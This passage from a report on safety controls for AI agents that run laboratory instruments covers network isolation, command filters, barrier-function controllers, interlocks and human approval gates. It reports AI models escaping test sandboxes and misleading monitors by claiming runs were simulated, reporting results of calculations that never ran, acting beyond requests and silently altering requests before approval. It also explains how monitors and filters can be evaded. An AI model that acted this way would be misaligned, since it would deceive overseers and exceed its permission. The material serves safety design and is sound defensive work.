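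Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that relies on the model's account can repeat the model's mistake, whereas the UK institute's alert came from network traffic, which did not depend on the model's claims. For a pump, the equivalent would be a flow sensor whose readings reach the monitor without passing through the model.

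Someone also has to act on the alert. OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to the right evaluation by 27 June, more than three weeks before the company stopped the ExploitGym runs. Its new response plan includes clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### The cost to realism

Isolation makes a test less realistic, because real attackers and scientists have internet access. GPT-5 also had access in the later rounds of its protein experiments. A model that cannot look up a paper or an instrument's manual may score below its true ability, and a developer who trusts the score may then choose safeguards that are too weak.

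The UK institute replies that evaluators can restrict network access without cutting it off entirely. It is building fine-grained network controls into its practice networks, which are meant to limit what an agent can do while keeping the tests realistic. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations. From now on, staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. The incident report does not include measurements of how much realism the controls preserve.

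For most equipment tests, stored copies of online material seem sufficient, because the model mainly needs the internet for reading. OpenAI does something similar for its high-risk research work, which can no longer reach the internet directly or indirectly and may use only a service that holds such copies. Cloud labs are harder to isolate because the order usually has to cross the internet. The evaluator would have to allow that one connection and accept whatever can travel over it.

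Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before its models escaped through flaws that were unknown at the time. This is a good reason not to rely on a single barrier, but isolation is still worthwhile, since ordinary isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents and probably most of the UK institute's.

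### Outside reviews and reporting

METR has become the usual outside reviewer. Anthropic has signed an agreement with it for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR will have wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The UK institute also plans a METR review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

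Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the United States has no federal requirement to report incidents involving a developer's internal models. They think the OpenAI incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, Illinois and New York laws, and that those laws require little more than a summary even when they apply. NIH's draft biosafety policy is stricter about equipment failures in high-containment laboratories.

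## Limiting the commands that reach the machine

Even on a closed network, a permitted command can set a temperature too high or drive a motor too far. An evaluator can instruct the model to stay within limits, or can place a check between the model and the machine to block unsafe commands regardless of why the model sent them.

### Why instructions are not enough

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents 100 tasks on a real one. Of these, 66 required the part of the system that controls the microscope. Four models each attempted every task three times. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 65 percent, compared with 32.8 percent for GPT-3.5.

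The preprint *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4o made errors in 29 percent of its 300 attempts, mostly by writing faulty code. In 5.7 percent of attempts, or about 17, it failed to keep to its instructions. In one log, the user asked only for a change to the cantilever setting, but after making it the agent also lowered the tip towards the sample and started a scan. All three commands were normal for this microscope, but nobody had asked for the last two, and moving a tip unexpectedly can damage it. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking".

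They responded by withholding the documentation for critical operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration. This makes dangerous commands less likely, but it doesn't check the commands that are sent. They decided against human review because waiting for people would slow the work.

Those models are old now, but newer ones also break rules that exist only in a prompt. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma et al., 2026) tested this with a simulated motor controller of the kind used at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray facility. It gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, 50 scenarios each, all designed to produce unsafe motor commands. With the safety rules in a prompt, 15 of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. Nine of the 15 were single moves that were too large, and four were moves to out-of-range positions. With the same rules written as code in the motor server,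 no unsafe command got through.

The zero is not very impressive, because the code enforced the same rules that the scenarios were designed to break. It provides no evidence about hazards that nobody had written a rule for. The 15 failures are more informative. These models were given the rules and still broke them about one time in 13, although the true rate is uncertain because the results come from a single pass.

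Tripathi and colleagues also saw models report detailed results from calculations that had never run. Their system now rejects reported results unless a tool call was carried out. This is another reason not to rely on a model's account of a run.

Newer models are much better at operating instruments, but their performance is uneven. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tried 105 agent configurations on 53 tests for a Zeiss X-ray microscope. Nearly every working configuration passed many of the simple control tests, but most failed several of the long workflows. They then trained a statistical model to predict which runs would pass. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests and 0.55 for unfamiliar tests. A good score on one set of tasks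 is therefore a poor reason to loosen the limits for another. Good scores on written safety tests are also a poor reason, because Sun and colleagues found across 33 models that multiple-choice safety scores were poor predictors of behaviour in laboratory settings.

Even an obedient model may not know enough about the machine to operate it safely. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), Cheng, Xu and colleagues had agents repair the tip of a microscope that can resolve single atoms. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded without further human help, in 71 and 116 minutes. But when the motor that moves the tip across the sample jammed, an agent that had not been told about the jam assumed the tip had left the crystal and ordered longer moves. The operator then explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage, but three more commands,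 totalling 6,000 steps, moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. If the motor is faulty, limiting the number of steps does not reliably limit how far the tip moves.

### The trapped-ion system

The most detailed published example of a command check comes from a Duke University physics laboratory that uses electric fields to hold ions (charged atoms) in a vacuum and lasers to cool and measure them. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 write its own control scripts. This gave the agent more freedom than GPT-5 had in the protein experiments, where GPT-5 filled in a structured file for a format check.

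The agent can reach the control system only through a program called the safety filter. A script goes through four stages:

1. **Code check.** The filter breaks the script into its grammatical parts and rejects it if it contains certain forbidden constructs, such as commands to start other programs on the host computer.
2. **Isolated simulation.** The script runs on a separate computer, with software models in place of the devices. This produces a list of every hardware operation that the script would perform.
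3. **Device bounds.** The filter compares each frequency, amplitude, phase, voltage and switching pulse with the limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. **Single-use authorisation.** If everything passes, the filter issues a token, a digital permission tied to the exact contents of one tool call. The token works once and cannot authorise a different call.

No language model takes part in the filter's decision, so a persuasive explanation from the agent makes no difference. The filter keeps a digital fingerprint of each approved script so that an identical copy can skip the simulation. These approvals do not expire, so an operator who tightens a limit, perhaps after a near miss, has to cancel the old approvals by hand. Otherwise, a script approved under the old limit could still run.

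The filter does not treat all equipment alike:

| Equipment or action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated devices with bounds | Automatic check and a single-use token | The filter can compare the planned operations with the limits |
| Waveform generator for a magnetic coil | Token issued by a person | The simulator does not cover it |
| Switching off the field that holds the ions | Token issued by a person | All the ions would be lost and need reloading |
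| Oxygen gas doser, including its valve and high-voltage line | Denied outright | The laboratory considers it especially hazardous |
| Oven that supplies the atoms | No connection to the agent | Its power supply is outside the control system, and the agent has no interface to it |

A person also reviews calls when the simulation cannot produce a verdict, for example because its computer is unavailable. Unlike the automatic tokens, a token from a person may allow a set number of uses. It stays valid between sessions until someone revokes it, so one human decision can cover several later actions.

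The oven is better protected than the gas doser. The doser's protection depends on the filter recognising and rejecting a command, whereas the agent has no way to send commands to the oven even if the filter fails. This remains true only while nobody connects the oven's power supply to something the agent can use.

### Three requests to the filter

The numbers in these examples are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose a device adjusts a laser beam, and the operator allows the agent to set the device to any frequency from 180 to 220 megahertz, at up to 0.50 of its full amplitude.

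The agent first requests a sweep from 195 to 205 megahertz in 41 settings, at an amplitude of 0.30. The code check finds nothing forbidden, and the simulation lists 41 settings, all within bounds. The filter issues a token and the script runs. If the agent changes even one setting afterwards, the new script needs its own check.

The second request runs the sweep six times, starting at an amplitude of 0.30 and adding 0.05 each time, so the last sweep would run at 0.55. That number appears in the simulated list of operations but not in the script, so a person skimming the code could miss it. The filter blocks the entire script, so the laser receives none of the 246 settings, including the 205 that were within bounds. The agent has to submit a corrected version.

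The third request adds a command to the original sweep, to open a new shutter that the operator has not added to the configuration. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what would happen. In its description of the filter, a script that uses an unlisted device is blocked and sent to a person, who can either set bounds for the device or authorise that one call. But in its table of the filter's boundaries, devices outside the configuration are out of scope, and commands to them pass. Only the first behaviour is default-deny, so a laboratory adopting the software would need to establish which one its version follows.

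### What the trapped-ion check cannot judge

Wang and colleagues designed the filter to protect hardware, and it does not judge whether an experiment makes sense. A script could stay within every limit and still spend an hour taking measurements that aren't useful. The operator often had to redirect the agent when it kept refining an approach that had stopped working.

The simulation also follows only one path through a script. Some experiments take a measurement and use the result to choose the next command. The simulated light detector always returns a count of zero, so if a script raises the laser power only after a high count, the simulation never reaches that command. The code check rejects scripts that visibly work this way, but it cannot detect every case. Simulating every path quickly becomes impractical, because 20 measurements with two possible outcomes each produce more than a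 million paths. The automatic guarantee therefore covers only scripts whose hardware commands do not depend on measurements taken during the run.

The operator's limits can be wrong or incomplete too. If three channels feed one laser beam and each may carry half a watt, the beam could reach 1.5 watts with every channel within its limit, so the operator has to add a separate limit for the total. Limits may also need to change with the sample. Cheng and colleagues' agent recorded in its notes a sequence of motor moves that is safe on one sample and dangerous on another.

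Even a correct limit on a command may not control its effect. In the same microscope study, the agent applied two pulses of the same voltage and duration. The first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it.

In adversarial tests, the filter blocked every ordinary command that exceeded a configured limit, but Wang and colleagues found gaps in its defences against deliberate evasion. They built it to catch an agent's mistakes, not its attempts to escape control. They plan to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code. An evaluator testing whether a model will work around restrictions would need stronger protection than the current version offers.

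The filter did not interfere with useful work. It approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set, and the agent built a working sequence of calibrations for the ion trap. The researchers also ran the system on a second laboratory's live control hardware, though without trapped ions. They have not yet done the long unattended run needed to measure how often an agent produces unsafe scripts in normal use.

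### How Safe-SDL defines a permitted operating domain

The trapped-ion filter compares commands with fixed numbers, but whether a command is safe can depend on the state of the equipment. Full heater power, for example, may be fine in a cold vessel and dangerous in a hot one. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for self-driving laboratories, handles this with the operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars that means the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work.

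The framework describes the laboratory at any moment by a list of *n* numbers, *x*, such as temperatures, pressures and positions. *X* is the set of all possible lists. The permitted domain, *C*, contains those that satisfy *m* rules:

*C* = { *x* in *X* : *cᵢ*(*x*) ≤ 0, for *i* = 1, …, *m* }

Each *cᵢ* is a function that gives zero or a negative number when the laboratory obeys rule *i*. For example, if a vessel's temperature *T* must not exceed 80 °C, the rule is *T* − 80 ≤ 0. At 75 °C, *T* − 80 is −5, which is allowed.

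The domain marks the boundary but doesn't limit how fast the laboratory may approach it. *Safe-SDL* limits that speed with control barrier functions, a technique from control engineering. Each hazard *j* in the set *J* has a function *hⱼ*(*x*) that measures the remaining safety margin in state *x*. The safe set, *S*, contains the states in which every margin is zero or more. For the vessel, *h* = 80 − *T*.

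The controller also needs to predict what a command will do:

*ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Here *ẋ* is the rate at which the state changes and *u* is the command. The term *f*(*x*) is the change that would happen without any command, and *g*(*x*) is how strongly the command affects the state. A command is acceptable if, for every hazard *j* in *J*,

∇*hⱼ*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) + ∇*hⱼ*(*x*)·*g*(*x*)*u* + *α*(*hⱼ*(*x*)) ≥ 0

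The gradient ∇*hⱼ* lists how much the margin changes as each number in *x* changes, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The sum of the first two terms is the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks. The function *α* is zero when the margin is zero and rises without limit as the margin grows. A common choice is *α*(*h*) = *γh*, where *γ* is a positive constant. The margin can then shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all once it reaches zero.

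If the AI system's command, *u*ₐᵢ, fails this test, the controller substitutes the closest command that passes:

*u*\* = the *u* in *U* that makes ‖*u* − *u*ₐᵢ‖² as small as possible

*U* is the set of commands available to the controller, ‖*u* − *u*ₐᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the two commands, and *u*\* is the command that goes to the machine.

To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the vessel cools by 1 °C a minute on its own, each percent of heater power warms it by 0.1 °C a minute, and *γ* is 0.2 per minute. The condition becomes

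1 − 0.1*u* + 0.2(80 − *T*) ≥ 0

The agent may use up to 50 percent power at 60 °C, up to 20 percent at 75 °C, and only the 10 percent that replaces lost heat at 80 °C. The controller allows a command for 40 percent power at 60 °C but reduces it to 20 percent at 75 °C.

This protection depends on accurate predictions. If the real heater were twice as strong as the controller assumed, the permitted 10 percent at 80 °C would warm the vessel by 1 °C a minute, taking it past the limit. A faulty temperature sensor could also let the vessel exceed the limit. Automatic correction can hide a model's mistakes from an evaluator, so the log would need to include both the command the model requested and the one that reached the heater.

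*Safe-SDL* adds a procedure for each operation. The system records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the change, checks the result against the rules, carries out the operation and confirms that the machine reached the intended state. Reserving the equipment stops two agents from sending it conflicting commands.

The paper reports no hardware test of the complete framework. Its examples come from other groups' systems, and deployment results are planned for later versions. The mathematics of barrier functions comes from established control theory, but it is still unknown whether the whole design would work in a laboratory run by a language model.

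### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Checks like these are easier to reuse across devices if the devices describe their controls and limits in the same way. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, which began as a collaboration with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, is meant to standardize these descriptions.

Because the standard has separate read and write commands, an evaluator could start by allowing the agent only read commands. Cheng and colleagues used a similar limit in their own software, where the agent could read the microscope's settings but could not change anything until the operator enabled state-changing commands. They also disabled the agent's control of the motor's voltage, even though the software could adjust it.

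Under Anthropic's standard, users can describe a device in ordinary language, including facts that may not be in its code, such as the weight of a robot arm. They can write the description themselves or let an agent interview them. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits will be enforced. The announcement doesn't specify which component enforces the limits or who checks that they are correct. If an agent helped write the file, a person would need to check the numbers before relying on them.

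An agent can also run many driver commands from a single code file, so the limits have to apply to every command in the file as well as to the request that starts it.

The early results are mostly about speed and reliability. Anthropic reports that integrating equipment took hours or minutes instead of weeks or months, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one type of experiment about three times faster. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that returned a laser to its required frequency without human help 99.3 percent of the time. These results are promising for automation, but they don't include a count of unsafe commands blocked or missed.

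Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, as the foaming samples at Genentech showed. The standard also does not yet work with hardware that has no programming interface. Besides the safety evaluations it has promised, the company is developing a roadmap for physical safety that includes stronger protection against misuse. Cheng and colleagues point out that even with a common format, software can expose only the measurements and controls an instrument has.

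### Software limits and physical interlocks

An interlock prevents an action unless a stated safe condition holds. For example, a switch on an enclosure door can cut the power to a motor whenever the door is open. Software could read the same switch and refuse to send the motor a command, but only if the software, its settings and its connection to the switch were all working correctly. A switch wired into the motor's power supply doesn't depend on any of them. Robot emergency stops benefit from the same independence.

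Some safety devices need no electronics. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of pressure vessels with relief valves and rupture discs, which release excess pressure even if the control system has failed completely. It recommends them as a last layer, behind normal control and automatic shutdown. A thermal cut-out, a switch that disconnects the heater above a set temperature, could protect the heated vessel similarly. It would still work if the controller's estimate of the heater's strength were wrong.

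Physical protection can also react much faster than a model or a person. Some materials experiments exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, so the protection has to be built into the equipment before the run begins.

Interlocks, however, are crude. A door switch cannot detect that a script has the wrong units, and a relief valve cannot detect that the agent chose the wrong liquid. Software can check those details, and an operator can set different limits for each experiment. But someone can widen a software limit for one run and forget to restore it. Changing a wired interlock usually takes more work, so casual changes are less likely.

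Software checks and interlocks can share sensors. Tripathi and colleagues' software checks a motor's limit switches before sending a command. If the switches also cut the motor's power directly, the protection would still work if the server failed. But some interlocks are programmable controllers, and one that accepts changes over a network the model can reach loses much of its independence.

Cutting the power is not always safe. In the Duke laboratory it could release every trapped ion, and in a reactor it could stop the cooling along with the heating. The designer of an interlock has to decide which parts should stop and which must keep running.

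## Deciding what a person must approve

A command can satisfy every software limit and interlock set before a run and still be wrong, for example because the agent has chosen the wrong liquid or is about to use up the last of a sample. An evaluator may want a person to decide such cases at an approval gate, a point where a command waits until a person or an automatic check authorises it. Approval takes time and people tire, so the evaluator has to choose which decisions a person should review.

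### From single commands to whole campaigns

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts the ways people control agents into categories, and approval during a run is the only one that pauses the agent for a human decision. The agent can pause before every step or only once, for a person to approve the whole plan. In a laboratory, a person might approve each command, each batch (such as a plate of samples or a script) or each campaign (a series of experiments with one goal). A person can also watch the run and be able to stop it, without approving anything in advance.

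| Level | What the person decides | What the person can catch | What the person is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each command | Whether this action goes ahead | A wrong setting or target, before anything moves | Harm that builds up over many harmless-looking commands |
| Each batch | Whether a set of actions goes ahead | Missing controls, an odd layout, an implausible total | One bad setting among hundreds |
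| Each campaign | The goal, materials, equipment and limits | An unsuitable material or an experiment that should not happen | Poor choices within the limits |
| Supervision with power to stop | Whether to let the run continue | Leaks, foam and other effects that no script shows | Anything faster than the person's reaction |

These levels work best in combination. In Google's VERID tests, an operator saw on video that the dye was settling, which nobody could have found by reading the script. But someone who is only watching can't limit harm until it has begun, so watching is a poor substitute for approval when the first wrong command could break something.

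### The time needed to review 36,000 reactions

OpenAI's GPT-5 protein project used 580 plates and more than 36,000 reactions, and its main experiments took place in six rounds. The table uses these totals to estimate how long human review would take. The review times are illustrative, and the project's staff did not work this way.

| Unit of approval | Decisions | Time for each | Total time | Average per reaction |
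|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 36,000 | 30 seconds | 300 hours | 30 seconds |
| Plate | 580 | 5 minutes | About 48 hours | About 5 seconds |
| Round | 6 | 2 hours | 12 hours | About 1 second |

Three hundred hours is seven and a half working weeks, which one person could just about fit into a six-month project. Monotony would probably be a bigger problem than time, because nearly every reaction would be fine.

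Reviewing plates takes about a sixth of the time and might have caught at least one of the project's two known design errors. A reviewer who knew the recipe could have noticed almost immediately that every well on one plate held only glucose and ribose. A person would have had to add up the ingredients to find the excess volume on the other plate, and a program is better suited to that check.

If a person approved only each round, they would review an average of 80 plates at once, since the six rounds used 480 of the 580 plates. The reviewer could still question a new reagent or the purpose of the experiments, but could easily overlook either faulty plate unless software had flagged it. The reviewer also couldn't correct a mistake partway through a round, so an error that the model repeated throughout would affect about 4,900 reactions before the next review.

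### A chemistry agent that works within approved limits

An evaluator can reduce these losses by having software check every request while a person approves the campaign. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes such a system at the University of Toronto. Researchers there used it to find which of six oxidant systems produced the most of an organic dye. The agent proposed the experiment, chemists reviewed it, and people prepared 28 wells by hand. The agent then chose which wells to measure on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass, and it interpreted the results.

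The researcher gives two permissions. One covers the campaign, including its objective, the permitted wells, the measurement method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. The other is a switch that allows the agent to act, which the researcher can turn off at any time. After that, the agent needs no approval for individual measurements, but it never reaches the instrument directly. Its requests go through several checks:

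1. Software around the agent compares the request with the approved limits and checks that nobody has pressed the emergency stop.
2. The laboratory's record system confirms that the user has access to the project and that the sample exists.
3. A service on the instrument's computer reserves the instrument, checks the method against an approved list and makes sure that the queue has room.
4. A status check immediately after submission looks for a failed launch.

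The physical screen produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. One oxidant clearly outperformed the others, and a separate analysis of the same measurements gave the same result. Three chemists judged that the agent's identification of the product was consistent with the evidence, and a reference sample confirmed it. At one point the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. If every injection had required approval, someone would have had to be available throughout.

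The checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One refusal stopped the agent from making an injection before the researcher had switched on its permission to act. The other 11 prevented duplicate requests or conflicts over the instrument and its queue. This shows the checks work in ordinary use, but none of the 12 requests was dangerous in itself. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues acknowledge the checks do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous and suggest adding a chemical safety assessment before a person approves the limits.

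The trial also exposed ways around the approved limits. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 injections, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database without a new approval. The agent had submitted 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and these did not count towards the campaign's limit. A reviewer of a similar system would need to check what the agent can do outside the campaign as well as inside it.

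Nobody used the emergency stop during the trial. By design, it blocks new submissions but does not interrupt an injection that the instrument has already started. That may be fine for a 0.2-microlitre injection, but a heater or robot arm would need a stop that halts the machine itself.

The researcher had every well measured, so the physical screen could not show how effectively the agent chooses wells when measurements are limited. To test this, the team ran 23 simulated campaigns in which Claude Opus 5 chose wells and received the archived results. It never found the best well with one or two injections, found it in two of three campaigns with four, and found it every time with eight or more. A random choice of eight wells would include the best one only 29 percent of the time.

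The limit also affected the agent's strategy. The agent typically found the best well at about its seventh injection, but in the one campaign that allowed all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on the 21st. Approving a generous limit may therefore make the search slower as well as more expensive. These results come from one model and one plate, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would choose in other experiments.

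### Operator approval at a particle accelerator

The Advanced Light Source, in California, uses a particle accelerator to supply X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Any interruption to the beam means at least 30 minutes of lost time and can disrupt dozens of experiments. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent there that turns a request in ordinary language into a plan, writes the code and runs it on the accelerator.

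The facility requires an operator's approval for all write access, meaning any code that can change the accelerator's settings. Code that only reads or analyses data can run without approval. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software framework behind the agent. The framework can show the operator the complete plan or code before anything happens, and the operator can approve, edit or reject it. It saves its state while it waits, so no work is lost if the review is slow.

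In the published demonstration, a physicist asked the agent to study a set of adjustable magnet arrays. The agent had to look up each device's recent range, move the device from one end of that range to the other and back, and measure the beam's height at 30 points along the way. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, which Hellert and colleagues describe as an improvement of two orders of magnitude. The measurement still took about an hour.

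The study measured how much preparation time the agent saved, not how well the operators reviewed its code. It reports that the system stayed strictly within the facility's safety constraints, but one successful demonstration can't show how often an operator would notice a bad script. Careful reading would also use up some of the time saved.

Operators can change how much approval *Osprey* requires by typing a short command during a session. This is convenient in a control room, but an evaluator would need to ensure that the model under test could not send the same command.

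### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a plate in a laboratory also takes extra effort, because the reviewer must explain the problem and wait for a new design, while approving it takes one click.

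Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts on such tasks. A laboratory supervisor who knows the instrument and will have to repair it is more like those experts than like an online worker.

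Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of approval for agent actions, a software experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Someone approving chemical reactions one at a time, at 30 seconds each, would reach the fiftieth in 25 minutes.

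An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that check the default in its product, so it had a reason to favor the check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Even so, the same decline over a session could occur in laboratories, where routine approvals may become just as repetitive. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

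In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests for individual actions but reject 39 percent of plans. This suggests that people engage more with plans, which would support asking them to approve whole batches or campaigns. But users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the figure does not show that they are better at spotting danger in plans than in individual actions.

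More information helps reviewers catch unsafe actions, but they still miss some. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions in office tasks. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests, at a median of 16 seconds per decision. With the full history organised around the action's consequences, they approved 24 percent and took 33 seconds. They also became slightly more likely to refuse safe requests. If laboratory reviewers performed similarly, they would still miss many errors when spending 30 seconds on each reaction. Half the requests in this study were unsafe, though, and errors in a laboratory may be far rarer and so easier to miss.

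Rules set in advance do not help if they only postpone the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who reviewed every action blocked about 60 percent of those that went beyond the task, while those who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" blocked only about 40 percent. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the action when asked.

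The comparison is imperfect because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules. The tasks, such as booking travel, were also very different from laboratory work. But an evaluator could make the same mistake by writing "ask a supervisor" beside every hazard. If the agent has no good reason to open a particular valve, a rule forbidding it means a tired supervisor is never asked to approve it.

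Reported accidents show a similar problem outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the effect clear. These reports leave out accidents that reviewers prevented, so the numbers cannot show how often review fails.

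### Published criteria for mandatory approval

Several groups have published criteria for sending a laboratory agent's action to a person:

- The action could cause irreversible damage. Wang and colleagues give this as the main reason for human authorisation in their trapped-ion system, and *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends confirmation for consequential or irreversible instrument actions.
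- The automatic check cannot judge the action, as with equipment in the trapped-ion system that the simulator does not cover.
- The action changes a shared facility's settings. The Advanced Light Source applies this rule to every write, however small.
- The action changes data on the host computer. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends confirmation here too.

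The rule about writes is the easiest to apply because nobody has to judge which changes are serious. It suits an agent that writes a few long scripts, but an agent that adjusts a pump every minute would generate repetitive approval requests, which people handle badly. A rule based on irreversible damage produces fewer requests, but somebody has to identify the irreversible actions beforehand.

These criteria mostly concern equipment and data. Danger to people needs stronger protection than an approval prompt. *Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform for X-ray instruments that asks the operator a yes-or-no question before high-stakes actions. To prevent injury, the platform relies on device controllers and separate safety systems, which refuse unsafe commands from anyone. The paper describes the platform's own controls as "not a primary safety mechanism".

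An evaluator also has to check which software contains the approval step. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* describes BAIT MCP, a tool server used with X-ray instruments, which has no approval step because its developers expect the harness to provide one. If the harness doesn't, commands go to the hardware without review. Evaluators often change harnesses to compare models, and such a change could remove the approval step without producing an error.

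### What the approver must see, know and be able to refuse

Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the approver four things:

- the original instructions, word for word
- the exact action that will happen, taken from the system's records and not from the agent's description
- the combined effect of that action and the relevant earlier steps
- the evidence for each statement, including any gaps

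An approval request for a pump could read "run pump 2 for 30 minutes" or "this will add 300 millilitres to a flask with room for 200". An approver could easily accept the first message and would probably question the second. Somebody has to check that the second message is correct, though, because a confident summary based on the wrong flask size would be worse than none.

The original request matters because an agent can change it before anyone reviews it. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026) describes an agent that sets up particle physics simulations. Its developers gave it 96 deliberately difficult requests that should not have gone ahead as written. The agent stopped 39. The other 57 reached the approval stage altered, often because the agent had dropped or reinterpreted part of the request without saying so. An approver who saw only the final version might find nothing wrong with it.

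*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo an action. This information would be at least as useful in a laboratory, where a person can turn off a heater but cannot remove a reagent from a mixture.

The approver also needs to know the equipment and its current state, such as which bottles are loaded, because the code alone does not show this. An evaluator could therefore have a scientist with the relevant expertise approve the campaign and have someone at the bench confirm what is loaded before each batch.

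The person approving an action must be able to refuse it in practice. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a supervisor who is blamed for every delay is likely to approve too much. Choosing an approver who has no stake in finishing the run may help. NIH's draft biosafety policy would similarly bar committee members from approving their own projects. In the Toronto trial, by contrast, the same researcher approved the limit on injections and then raised it.

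A refusal also has to cover other ways of getting the same result. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the intended boundary. If a supervisor refuses to let an agent heat a sample with one device, the refusal should also cover heating it with another.

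Approval should be equally specific. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends tying each approval to a particular target, change and set of conditions, and rechecking it immediately before the action. An agent's record of a past approval should never authorise a later action. For example, a supervisor may have approved a flow rate when the flask was empty, but by the afternoon the flask could be nearly full.

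## Testing with robots near people

Someone can walk into a robot's path moments after a supervisor approves its next movement. Factories have long protected workers from robots that may not detect them, so an evaluator who connects a language model to a robot can start from existing rules. But most of those rules assume that someone knows in advance what the robot will do.

### What ISO 10218 requires

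ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its current edition, published in February 2025, is the first since 2011. Part 1 deals with the robot and Part 2 with the complete installation. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU recognised both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. EU authorities will therefore presume that a manufacturer who follows the standards meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

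*Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) explains that Part 2 distinguishes between a robot application and a robot cell. The application includes the robot's gripper or other tool, its intended use, the task program and the objects it handles. It becomes a cell once it has safeguards that protect people, such as a fence, a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it), a scanner or the robot's own safety functions. Nelson Shea, who has chaired ISO's working group on the subject, adds that Part 2 also applies to buyers who assemble the equipment themselves. These buyers would include an AI laboratory that bolts a robot arm to a bench.

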